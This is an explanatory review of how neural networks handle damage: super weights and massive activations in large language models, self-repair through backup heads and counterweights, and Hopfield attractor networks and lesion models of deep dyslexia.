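A super weight connects one hidden MLP neuron to one entry of the residual stream. The MLP's output to that entry is a sum of thousands of terms, each a neuron's activation times a weight. These terms are normally small, but the super weight and its neuron's activation are both unusually large, so their product dominates the sum and creates a spike in the stream. Losing the neuron would remove the same product, so it should do at least as much harm as losing the weight.

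*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already described these spikes. In Llama-2-7B they occur in two of the 4,096 entries of the residual stream, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest averages about 2,557, compared with about 0.2 for a typical entry. Zeroing the four spikes where they first appear made perplexity too large for the computer to represent, while zeroing four entries of ordinary size had no effect.

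#### Why removing a spike does so much harm

Each block of a transformer rescales the residual stream before reading it, and this makes the rest of the vector depend on the spikes. In the notation of Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, a vector **h** with *d* entries becomes

√*d* · **h** / ‖**h**‖

where ‖**h**‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. At the first token of Llama-2-7B, the two spikes are about 2,557 and −1,507, which makes the length about 2,970. An ordinary entry of 0.2 then shrinks to 0.004, so later blocks read almost the same vector whatever the token is. If the spikes vanish and every other entry is about 0.2, the length drops to about 13 and the same entry becomes 1.0. Losing two numbers has made all the others about 230 times larger from the point of view of every later block.

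The effect reaches other tokens through attention. In Llama-2-7B, from the third layer onward, most attention goes to the tokens that have spikes. Each head has to distribute a fixed total of attention among the tokens, and any surplus can go to a token that contributes nearly the same thing every time. Without the spikes, that attention goes to other tokens, or the same tokens contribute something different from usual.

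Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or two early blocks create the spikes, the middle blocks leave them almost unchanged, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) also attributes the spikes to particular MLP blocks and to a few entries with exceptionally strong amplification. In Llama-2-7B, the MLP of the second layer creates the spikes and the MLP of the thirty-first cancels them. The language part of LLaVA-1.5 is a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, and its four critical down-projection entries are in these same two layers, two in each. We would expect this if the four entries create and then cancel the two spikes, which would also help to explain why the critical neurons in the 21 models cluster in the first and last layers.

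For the simple readout of the previous section, inverting a neuron does twice as much harm as zeroing it. But when Qin and colleagues inverted the seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B, perplexity rose only from 5.5 to 25.8, whereas zeroing them raised it to 3.85 million. Inversion preserves the squares of the neurons' outputs, and so the length of a vector that they dominate. Halving the outputs raised perplexity only to 6.1, which also makes sense if a spike half as large is still much larger than everything else. But reducing them to 30% raised it to 2,194, which is harder to explain this way.

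Other evidence also counts against simply equating the critical neurons with massive activations. Qin and colleagues found that zeroing up to 1,000 neurons chosen for the size of their activations did far less damage than zeroing their own small sets of critical neurons. They also got the same collapse at three levels of numerical precision, but this rules out only rounding errors, not massive activations, since losing a real spike would do as much harm at any precision. Restoring the spike in Llama-7B after removing its super weight recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must do something else as well.

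#### No concept in particular

These units don't seem to represent any particular concept. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues found the same shift across 500 prompts, where the probability of "the" about doubled and that of a comma rose about tenfold. The probability shifts to tokens that are common in any text, rather than to words related to the right answer, such as "warm".

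Other small groups of neurons have narrower roles. Lu and colleagues cite work that traced trained safety behaviours, including refusal, to a tiny fraction of a model's neurons.

#### Which models have super weights

Researchers have not found a super weight in every model. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed the published super weights from five models, and all five collapsed. They removed the largest weights from five other models, with no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights aren't universal, but the second test shows only that size is a bad way to find them, as the 7,000 outlying weights in Llama-7B had already suggested.

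Models that send each token to a few of many experts may better tolerate losing a few weights. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) found candidate super weights in every such model he tried, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text without them. He suspects that training the other models to spread work evenly among experts kept any one weight from becoming indispensable, but he didn't test this.

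### What average-value controls show

All of these collapses came from setting something to zero. A value that is normally in the thousands and hardly varies was never zero in training, so the collapse could come from the abnormal value itself (spoofing) rather than from lost information. Replacing the value with its average tests this.

For massive activations the result is clear. Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four spikes in Llama-2-7B to their averages, and accuracy went from 68.95% to 68.94%. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on many more models. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

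| Model | Intact | Spikes set to zero | Spikes set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Replacing the spikes with their averages did no harm in any of these models, so the spikes carry essentially no information about the text to later layers. They work like a constant that the designers could have built in. Setting the spikes to zero was ruinous in some models and nearly harmless in others, and Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which.

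This changes what the collapse means, but a unit that actually failed would still cause it. The unit would output zero, or another value far from its average, and the model would break even though the unit stored no concept.

Replacing the activations of critical neurons with their averages does not always restore a model's performance. Ji and colleagues looked for neurons that were among the most active on each of four prompts, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, programming and other languages. They found 90 of these "keystone neurons" in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing them reduced accuracy to zero on four benchmarks, and so did fixing each at its average over a response or at its value for the first generated token. They conclude that the activations of these neurons have to vary from token to token.

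The two results may not conflict, because the interventions differ. Owen and colleagues used one average for first tokens and another for later ones, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses a separate average for each position. Ji and colleagues held each neuron at one value throughout. A single value would be wrong at almost every position for a neuron whose activation is very large at one position and small at the rest, although keystone neurons vary relatively little. Ji and colleagues' set also contains 90 units from attention as well as MLP blocks, and some of those units may well carry information about the text. Qin and colleagues tested scaled values rather than averages on the critical neurons in the 21 models, so it remains uncertain how much of that damage comes from setting the neurons to zero.

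Models can work without the spikes known as massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained models with an explicit constant built into the attention mechanism, and the spikes did not develop. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed them by changing where the rescaling happens, without making the model worse at predicting text. A substitute can sometimes be added even after training. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, reports that a small trained patch recovered about 93% of what OLMo-1B lost with its super weight, through a different and more distributed mechanism.

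### What a collapsed model still knows

Qin and colleagues set the critical neurons to zero in three models of about 70 billion parameters, and all three models then scored exactly zero on seven benchmarks. But several of these benchmarks require a usable written answer. The general-knowledge test accepts only answers phrased in a set way, so a model that prints backslashes scores zero regardless of what it still represents internally.

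A damaged language model can beat chance on multiple-choice tests even when it can no longer produce sensible text. It only has to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, which it can do even when nonsense is more probable than any of them. After OLMo-7B lost its super weights, its perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but Subramanian and colleagues found that it still got 60.5% of four-choice science questions right, down from 73.3% and well above the 25% expected from guessing. Wesel found that Qwen3-MoE also stayed above the guessing rate on multiple-choice questions while producing gibberish in conversation. The smaller OLMo-1B, however, fell to 27%, close to the guessing rate.

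Without its 126 keystone neurons, Qwen3-8B scored zero on all four of Ji and colleagues' benchmarks, but its perplexity on ordinary web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5.

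## How other components offset a lost one in language models

When a language model loses a component, its output often changes less than the component's contribution would suggest. Other components may contribute more to the answer than before, or stop suppressing it. Researchers call this self-repair. It can mask the loss of components that carry information about the text, but it doesn't make up for losing the few units that produce the model's largest constant values.

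### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Researchers first found self-repair in GPT-2 Small, on the kind of task that Li and Janson used. In this case, John is the giver and "Mary" is the right answer. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" from earlier in the sentence and raise its score. When Kevin Wang and colleagues, who mapped this circuit, disabled the name movers, other heads took over much of the copying. They called these other heads backup name movers.

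In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backup heads compensated for the lost name movers. Removing the three name movers reduced the margin of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backup heads at their original outputs, the margin was about 0.6 lower than when those heads could respond, so the change in the backup heads helped preserve the answer.

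The backup heads seem to respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general. Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for the damage their removal caused. When they looked for components that became more important as a result, the backup heads no longer stood out.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar when a much larger model, Chinchilla 7B, recalled facts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred token. Its total effect is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output by resampling. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though it should be at least as large, because later layers also lose information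 they might have used.

The researchers traced the difference to two changes. In their examples, after they disabled one attention layer, a later attention layer added more to the answer's score, while most others hardly changed. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, also lowered it less. Over 1,209 factual prompts, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score when the disabled layer was in the middle of the network. When the disabled layer was later in the network, more of the compensation came from the MLP blocks, and at layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it did.

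Chinchilla 7B compensates for lost components even though DeepMind trained it without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Dropout therefore can't be necessary for this compensation, though Wang and colleagues had suspected that it produces backup heads. McGrath and colleagues speculate that ordinary training sometimes breaks a component by accident and so rewards robustness as dropout does, but they didn't test this.

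They also give two toy circuits that ablation can't distinguish. In both, the output is a signal *x* plus the response of a second component. In one circuit, the second component always sends −*x*, so the output is zero with or without the signal. In the other, it sends nothing while *x* is intact and supplies the missing value when *x* is lost. Removing *x* leaves the output unchanged in both circuits, but only the second repairs the loss.

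### Rescaling and relaxed opposition

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads while models processed ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, and part of it came from a step that involves no other head or neuron.

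That step is LayerNorm, the rescaling that divides the residual stream by a number *S* proportional to its length. A head that contributes to the right answer usually points in much the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing it makes the stream shorter, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If *S*′ is the value after the removal, then

change in score = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × old score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's direct effect

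Suppose the old score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in length offsets more than half of the loss. But the final rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it reduces the measured loss without correcting an answer that has become wrong.

How often the residual stream becomes shorter after a head is ablated depends on the ablation method. For one late head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the stream became shorter in 91% of cases under resampling, 99% under averaging and 100% under zeroing. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

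Another part of self-repair comes from later neurons that normally cancel some of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds *x* to a score and a later neuron, responding to the head's output, subtracts 0.7*x*. Together they add 0.3*x*. Without the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the score falls by 0.3*x* instead of *x*. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, where "erasure" means the neuron's cancelling effect, not erasure in the coding-theory sense.

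When an attention head is removed, a few neurons can account for much of the compensation. In more than 40% of the cases examined in Llama-7B, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the last MLP block offset at least 10% of the removed head's direct effect. But the neurons that compensated most varied from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but these changes largely cancelled out.

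The amount of repair varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, and the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. They also warned that some self-repair may be a by-product of pushing a model into states that no real input produces.

The researchers suggested that other components could offset a lost one because each layer reduces the error remaining in the residual stream, which holds a draft of the answer. They call this the iterative inference hypothesis. If an early head fails to copy a name, the stream still contains the information that a name is needed, and a later head can copy it. In support of this, the backup heads also copy names in other kinds of text, and they began to do so in this task when the researchers gave them the stream that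 the main name movers normally read. However, heads with very basic functions, such as keeping track of the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

### Every ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair has one main explanation. The components that appear to compensate, they argue, were already opposing the lost signal in the intact model, and the ablation merely lifts that opposition. A single deletion can't test this, because a component that switches on after a loss can give the same result as one that always responds in proportion to the signal. The researchers therefore varied the amount of damage.

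They asked four models whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model they identified one or two "core" neurons that strongly supported the right verdict on both kinds of statement. They then set each core neuron's activation to

*m* + λ(*a* − *a*′)/2

where *a* is its normal activation on the current statement, *a*′ is its activation on the partner, and *m* is the midpoint between them. They call λ the dose. At λ = +1 the neuron is intact. At 0 it has the same activation for both statements, so it carries no information about which one is true. At −1 it has the activation that belongs to the opposite statement. This last case is an inversion of the neuron's message, which need not mean reversing the sign of its activation.

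Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and −1 on its false partner. The midpoint is 1, and the three doses give activations of 3, 1 and −1. Setting the neuron to zero corresponds to λ = −0.5, which partly inverts the message rather than just removing it. If the activation on the false partner were 1 instead, zeroing would correspond to λ = −2, or twice a full inversion. The same ablation can therefore do very different amounts of damage to different statements.

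Replacing a neuron's activation with an average or a resampled value has the same problem. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the average activation gives a dose of 0 overall, but the dose can be far from 0 for a pair whose activations are close together. Ahmad and colleagues found doses with magnitudes as large as 5.1. Resampling from the same set of statements is about equally likely to leave the neuron intact or invert it. Some of the noise in earlier studies may therefore have come from uneven damage rather than erratic repair.

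#### The dose law

To measure another unit's contribution, the researchers replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement, with the core neurons at the matching dose, and recorded how far the margin for the right verdict fell. A positive contribution *E* supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it. They propose that

*E*(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no information about the verdict, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit is a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it opposes the core, and a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes on the core's signal.

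Take an invented counterweight with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5:

| State of the core | Dose λ | Calculation | Contribution *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | +1 | 0.5 − 1.5 | −1 |
| No message | 0 | 0.5 + 0 | 0.5 |
| Inverted | −1 | 0.5 + 1.5 | 2 |

The unit opposes the core in every row. The first two rows alone could suggest that the model activated a backup, because the unit hinders the right answer in the first and helps it in the second. In the last row, the core favours the wrong verdict, so the unit supports the right one by opposing the core.

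If the core contributes 4λ to the margin, the core and counterweight together contribute 4λ + 0.5 − 1.5λ, or 0.5 + 2.5λ. Removing the core's message lowers the margin from 3 to 0.5. If the counterweight had stayed at −1, the margin would have been −1 and the verdict wrong, so its response looks like repair. But a network with no counterweight, a core that contributes 2.5λ and a steady 0.5 from elsewhere would have the same margin at every λ. On this account, much apparent repair means only that the core influenced the result less than its direct effect suggested.

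### Counterweights in four models

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units downstream of the core: 54 MLP neurons and 27 other fixed patterns that components write to the residual stream, nearly all of them in attention heads. The response to the core was reliably different from zero in 68 units, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted lines to the results at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the results at +½ and −½. The predictions had an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

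In the table below, the total margin is the margin for the right verdict on true statements plus the same margin on false ones. The last two columns show how much one prominent counterweight in each model contributes, summed in the same way.

| Model | Core neurons | Total margin, intact | Total margin, core inverted | Fall | Counterweight, intact | Counterweight, core inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
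| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% | −5.7 | −1.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% | −1.5 | +0.1 |

Inverting just one or two neurons, in models with hundreds of thousands, thus cut the total margin by more than half, though the average verdict stayed correct. Ahmad and colleagues describe this fall as the core's share of the verdict, but inversion counts a neuron's contribution twice. If the margin falls roughly in proportion to the change in that contribution, removing the core's contribution would lower the margin by only about 26–28%.

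When the verdict survives, most of the remaining margin must come from other parts of the network that also carry information about whether the statement is true, because the counterweights make up for only a small part of the loss. In three of the four models, the researchers estimate that the main counterweights made up for about 6–11% of the lost margin, and Llama's made up for less. In the base versions of the same three models, before instruction tuning, the estimates were higher, at 11–27%. Qwen's counterweight still worked against the right verdict when the core was inverted, but less strongly than before.

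Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three counterweights the researchers checked. It multiplies by a positive number, so it can't turn opposition into support. This doesn't refute Rushing and Nanda's 30% estimate, because they removed heads, whereas inverting a neuron replaces one output with another and doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

The trained weights provide separate evidence that the opposition exists before any damage. Ahmad and colleagues compared the pattern that each core neuron writes to the stream with the patterns that later units read from it. Units with a closer match tended to have a larger γ, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. The match predicts the size of γ but not whether the unit is a counterweight or a relay.

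#### How far the law reaches

These results all concern one task and one word of output. The researchers also chose units whose output clearly raises or lowers the scores of words such as "true", "false" and "fake". Units without such a clear effect on particular words may behave differently, and the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays probably wouldn't hold for a random sample.

The figure of 68 out of 81 is also weaker evidence for a straight line than it appears, because a unit only needed a slope that differed reliably from zero to count as following the law. Curves predicted the results at +½ and −½ considerably better than lines did, although the curvature was small. Most responses levelled off past full inversion. The experiments support a steady opposition that grows with the core's signal, but they don't establish that the growth is linear.

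### Standing opposition or dormant backups

The name-completion circuit allows a direct comparison, because Gong and colleagues describe its backup heads as dormant until the name movers fail. Ahmad and colleagues applied their doses to two of the name movers, using pairs of sentences with the two names swapped. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, all as counterweights. Five of these were backup heads, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. The strongest response, with a slope of −0.89, came from a head that Callum McDougall and colleagues had already identified as a copy suppressor, which lowers the score of whatever token the model is about to predict.

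Neither description fits the backup heads perfectly. They contributed 0.57 to the margin in the intact model, so as a group they were neither dormant nor working against the answer. A head that supports the answer can still have a negative slope if it contributes less when the name movers are active. But the slopes Ahmad and colleagues measured for seven backup heads total only about −0.32, whereas the backups' contribution rose by 1.11 when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers.

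The two experiments removed different things, which may explain why their results differ. Swapping the names changes which name the name movers send but leaves intact any sign that they have sent one, while deleting the heads removes both. If backup heads respond mainly to whether a name has arrived, as the iterative inference hypothesis suggests, they would react much more to deletion than to a swap. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that become active only after a loss.

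Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues measured both kinds of response in the same model in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026). When they removed the ten most important name-copying heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, the margin fell by 0.97 less than the heads had contributed. Of that difference, 0.32 came from weaker suppression by the copy suppressors, 0.51 from changes in all the other heads and MLP blocks, and 0.14 from rescaling.

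The copy suppressors had been lowering the margin by 0.41, so they could restore at most 0.41 by becoming inactive. Once 20 or more heads were missing, the other components contributed at least twice as much to the repair as the suppressors did. The known suppressors therefore can't account for all of the repair. This doesn't prove that dormant backups exist, because some of the other components may also have been lowering the margin before the heads were removed, without the researchers identifying them.

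### Less repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained on the same data in the same order. In each model they removed enough name-copying heads to take away a direct contribution of about 0.8. The last column shows the results when they also held the copy suppressors and the main backup heads at their original outputs.

| Parameters | Contribution removed | Fall in margin | Share offset | Fall with the responses blocked |
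|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, the margin ended up slightly above its original value, but the two largest offset only about a third of the loss. One reason is that copy suppressors lower the margin less in larger models, so the margin recovers less when they weaken. They lowered it by about 1.1 in the smallest model but by only 0.2 in the largest. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models tend to give the right name too large a margin in their middle layers and then reduce it. In the two largest models, the margin peaked at the final layer, so there was no excess to correct.

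Backup heads still helped in the largest model. When they were held at their original outputs, the margin fell by 0.88 instead of 0.58. But the total change across all the attention heads that could act as backups was only 0.07, perhaps because some heads offset the loss while others added to it.

The same trend appeared when the damage came from rounding a model's weights, which engineers often do to save memory. When Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of the name-copying heads to 4 bits, 55% of the loss in the heads' contribution carried through to the output in the smallest model and 91% in the largest. Compression that looks harmless in a small model may therefore do more damage in a large one. However, the evidence comes mainly from one task and from models of up to 12 billion parameters. The 70% restoration in Chinchilla 7B on factual prompts also suggests that size isn't the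 only factor.

### Whether self-repair corrects errors

A counterweight subtracts a share of the core's output, whether that output is right or wrong. It subtracts less when the core is damaged, just as it does when a healthy core produces little output. Unlike the decoder of an error-correcting code, it doesn't reconstruct the original output. The small Pythia models also show that the response isn't set to restore the original margin, since their margins went past it.

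A counterweight also cannot recover information that only the core had. In the invented example, the 0.5 that remains at λ = 0 must come from evidence that reached the unit by another route, which is ordinary redundancy. The counterweight only stops cancelling part of the core's signal once that signal is gone. This makes the network more tolerant of a fault in the core, but the counterweight reduces the margin when nothing is wrong.

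Backup heads come closer to error correction. The name "Mary" is still in the prompt after the name movers fail, so another head can copy it from there. If the backup heads respond to the absence of a copied name, they are in effect detecting an erasure and filling it in. Corruption is a harder test because a wrong name still looks like a name. When Ahmad and colleagues made the name movers send the wrong name, the backup heads responded only weakly. The copy suppressor responded strongly, but it opposes the right name as readily as the wrong one.

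## When damage turns one concept into another

A network with feedback can rebuild a damaged pattern of activity, whereas counterweights and backup heads only change how much support an answer gets. The network's neurons keep sending their outputs back to one another until the activity settles into a stable pattern, called an attractor. If a pattern is slightly damaged, the network usually restores it, but after heavier damage it can settle into a different attractor and produce a complete pattern for the wrong concept.

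### How a Hopfield network restores a pattern

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, introduced the standard model of this process. He wanted a memory that could recover a whole item from part of it, such as a full journal reference from a misspelt author's name and a year. In the notation of Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, each unit *x* is +1 when it fires and −1 when it is silent. The units update one at a time in random order. Each adds up the outputs of all the others, weighted by the connection strengths *J*, and takes the sign of the total:

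xᵢ ← sign( Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ · xⱼ )

The connections store the patterns. If ξᵢ is the value of unit *i* in a pattern and *N* is the number of units, then

Jᵢⱼ = (1/*N*) · Σ ξᵢ ξⱼ

where the sum runs over all stored patterns. Two units that have the same value in most patterns push each other towards the same value, and two that usually differ push each other apart.

Hopfield showed that the activity always settles, because no update can raise the quantity

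E = −½ Σᵢⱼ xᵢ Jᵢⱼ xⱼ

which he called the energy. We can picture it as the height of a landscape in which every possible pattern of activity is a place. The activity moves downhill until it reaches the bottom of a valley, which is an attractor. All the starting points that lead to the same valley make up its basin of attraction.

#### One pattern in 100 units

Suppose 100 units store a single pattern, and *k* of them start with the wrong value. Each update sets one unit to the value supported by most of the other 99. Correct units support the pattern, and wrong ones support its inverse, in which every value has the opposite sign. The majority for the pattern is 99 − 2*k* when a correct unit updates and 101 − 2*k* when a wrong one does, because a unit's own value doesn't count.

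| Wrong units at the start | Majority when a correct unit updates | Majority when a wrong unit updates | Energy | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79 | 81 | −32 | Pattern |
| 49 | 1 | 3 | −0.02 | Pattern |
| 50 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Either |
| 51 | −3 | −1 | −0.02 | Inverse |
| 90 | −81 | −79 | −32 | Inverse |

With 49 of the 100 units wrong, each update corrects a wrong unit or leaves a correct one alone, until all are right. With 51 wrong, each update flips a correct unit or leaves a wrong one alone, until all are wrong and the network holds the inverse of the pattern. With exactly 50 wrong, the first unit to update always flips, which decides the outcome. The inverse is as stable as the pattern itself because reversing every unit leaves the energy unchanged.

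This network is a repetition code with 100 copies of one bit. Its two valid patterns differ in 100 positions, so it can correct 49 corruptions, the most that coding theory allows. The units that hold the pattern also correct it, so the network needs no separate voter, unlike the code with three copies. If 40 units die and output 0 from then on, the other 60 still restore their part of the pattern as long as fewer than 30 of them are wrong. A unit that is faulty but not dead always outputs +1 or −1, so it can add only one wrong vote at a time.

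#### Two similar patterns

When a network stores many concepts, the nearest rival is usually much closer than the inverse. Suppose the 100 units store "wolf" and "dog", whose patterns differ in 20 units and agree in the other 80. If the activity starts as "wolf" with errors in 39 of the shared units, the network corrects all of them. If instead 11 of the 20 differing units are wrong, it settles on "dog". As in the margin calculation, units with the same value in both patterns don't affect the choice between them.

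Dead units can produce the same result without sending any false signals. Suppose a blurry picture of a wolf sets 13 of the units that differ between "wolf" and "dog" correctly and 7 wrongly. The intact network settles on "wolf". If 8 of the 13 correct units die, only 5 remain against the 7 wrong ones, and the network settles on "dog". The damage has moved the boundary between the two basins, so the same picture now falls on the "dog" side.

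A simple readout in this situation would favor "dog" only narrowly, and the small margin would be a sign that something was wrong. The attractor network removes that evidence by changing the 5 remaining "wolf" units to match "dog", so every later stage receives a perfect "dog" pattern in all the surviving units.

Hopfield also described a way to avoid some wrong answers. In his version, inactive units send 0. If every unit needs a certain amount of input before it fires, the state in which all units are inactive is likely to become another attractor. A starting state that doesn't resemble any stored pattern closely enough then ends there, which later stages can treat as "not recognised". The network gives a warning instead of an answer, as a decoder does when it reports an erasure.

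### Crowding and false memories

Storing more patterns makes each pattern's basin smaller. Hopfield stored five random patterns in a network of 30 units, then started it with some units wrong. It reached the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time with up to 5 wrong units, but only about 20% of the time with 12. With a single stored pattern, it would have recovered from 14.

Interference between patterns limits how many a network can store. Each stored pattern contributes to every connection, so when the network is in one pattern, the others act as noise. When Hopfield stored 15 random patterns in 100 units and started the network exactly at each one, only about half stayed nearly intact, and the rest changed into something quite different. He put the limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit, and *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) gives 0.14. Adding patterns beyond this limit makes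 all the stored ones unstable.

With 100 neurons, the simple readout described earlier could distinguish about seventy times as many concepts, but it only had to rank them. A Hopfield network must restore the value of every unit using one shared set of connections.

Crowding also creates attractors that nobody stored. According to Yampolskaya and Mehta, the most common are blends of an odd number of patterns. In a blend of three, each unit takes the value it has in at least two of the patterns. If the patterns are random, the blend matches each of them in about 75% of units, so it is a stable mixture of the three concepts rather than an accurate copy of any one. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) calls these attractors spurious memories and attributes them to energy valleys that lie too close together. In Hopfield's network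 of 30 units, about 85% of random starts ended in a stored pattern or its inverse, and 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

Similar patterns can merge even in a network that isn't full. Hopfield stored seven random patterns in 100 units and added an eighth that differed from one of them in 30, 20 or 10 units. When the two similar patterns differed in 30 units, both usually remained stable. At 20, they usually stayed separate but shifted. At 10, they often fused into a single attractor.

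Yampolskaya and Mehta describe later, "modern" Hopfield networks whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of units, because a sharper rule for choosing among patterns suppresses the interference. But storing more patterns usually reduces how much error a network can correct. *Associative content-addressable networks with exponentially many robust stable states* (2017) notes that earlier high-capacity designs had small basins, and uses coding theory to build a high-capacity network with large ones.

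Losing connections degrades a Hopfield network gradually. When Hopfield kept only one of the two connections between each pair of units, the ratio of signal to interference fell by about 29%. By his formula, a network of 100 units with ten stored patterns would then set a given unit to the wrong value about 5% of the time, up from 0.9%.

### Reading "river" as "ocean"

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, sometimes read a word aloud as another word with a related meaning. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, give the example of reading "river" as "ocean". Nearly all these patients also make visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals", and mixed errors, such as "skirt" for "shirt". This combination was hard to explain because, if one part of the brain handles how words look and another handles what they mean, a patient who makes both kinds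 of error should have two separate injuries, which would be unlikely to occur together so often.

Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, showed that a single injury is enough to turn one concept into another if word meanings are attractors. They trained a network to turn the letters of 40 short words into meanings. The words named indoor objects, animals, body parts, foods or outdoor objects. Each meaning was a pattern over 68 features, such as "has legs", "sweet" or "made of metal", and a typical word had about 15 active features.

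The letters activated 28 input units, which fed 40 intermediate units, which fed the 68 feature units. The feature units also exchanged signals with 60 "clean-up" units. This loop gave the network its attractors, because signals circulating through it could move a rough first guess at a meaning towards the exact meaning of a known word.

Hinton and Shallice then removed units or connections, or added random noise to the weights. They counted the damaged network's output as a response only if it was close to a word's meaning and clearly closer to that meaning than to any other word's. Otherwise they counted it as an omission. For the input "cat", they would class "dog" as a semantic error, "cot" as visual, "rat" as mixed and "mug" as unrelated.

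Damage almost anywhere produced semantic, visual and mixed errors more often than random guessing would. The one exception was damage to the connections from the feature units to the clean-up units, which also did the least harm. Damage near the letters caused relatively more visual errors, and damage near the meanings caused relatively more semantic ones, but even damage confined to the clean-up loop caused some visual errors.

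#### Why one lesion causes both kinds of error

The words "cat" and "cot" look alike but have very different meanings, and it is hard to train a network to turn similar inputs into very different outputs. Attractors make this easier because the network's initial outputs for the two words can be fairly similar. As long as each output falls in the right basin, feedback then moves it to the correct meaning.

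In this arrangement, some basin boundaries separate words that look alike, and others separate words with similar meanings. Damage to the clean-up loop shifts the boundaries, so the normal first guess for "cat" may now lie in the basin of "cot" or "dog". Damage closer to the letters shifts the first guess instead, with much the same result. In both cases, the loop then fills in the meaning of the word whose basin contains the guess.

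An undamaged part of the system can add a second error. Some patients make mistakes such as reading "sympathy" as "orchestra", presumably by way of "symphony". After Plaut and Shallice added a second network that turned meanings into sounds, single lesions produced errors of this kind. The damaged first network came close to the meaning of a similar-looking word, and the intact second network settled on a neighbour of that meaning.

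#### How general the result is

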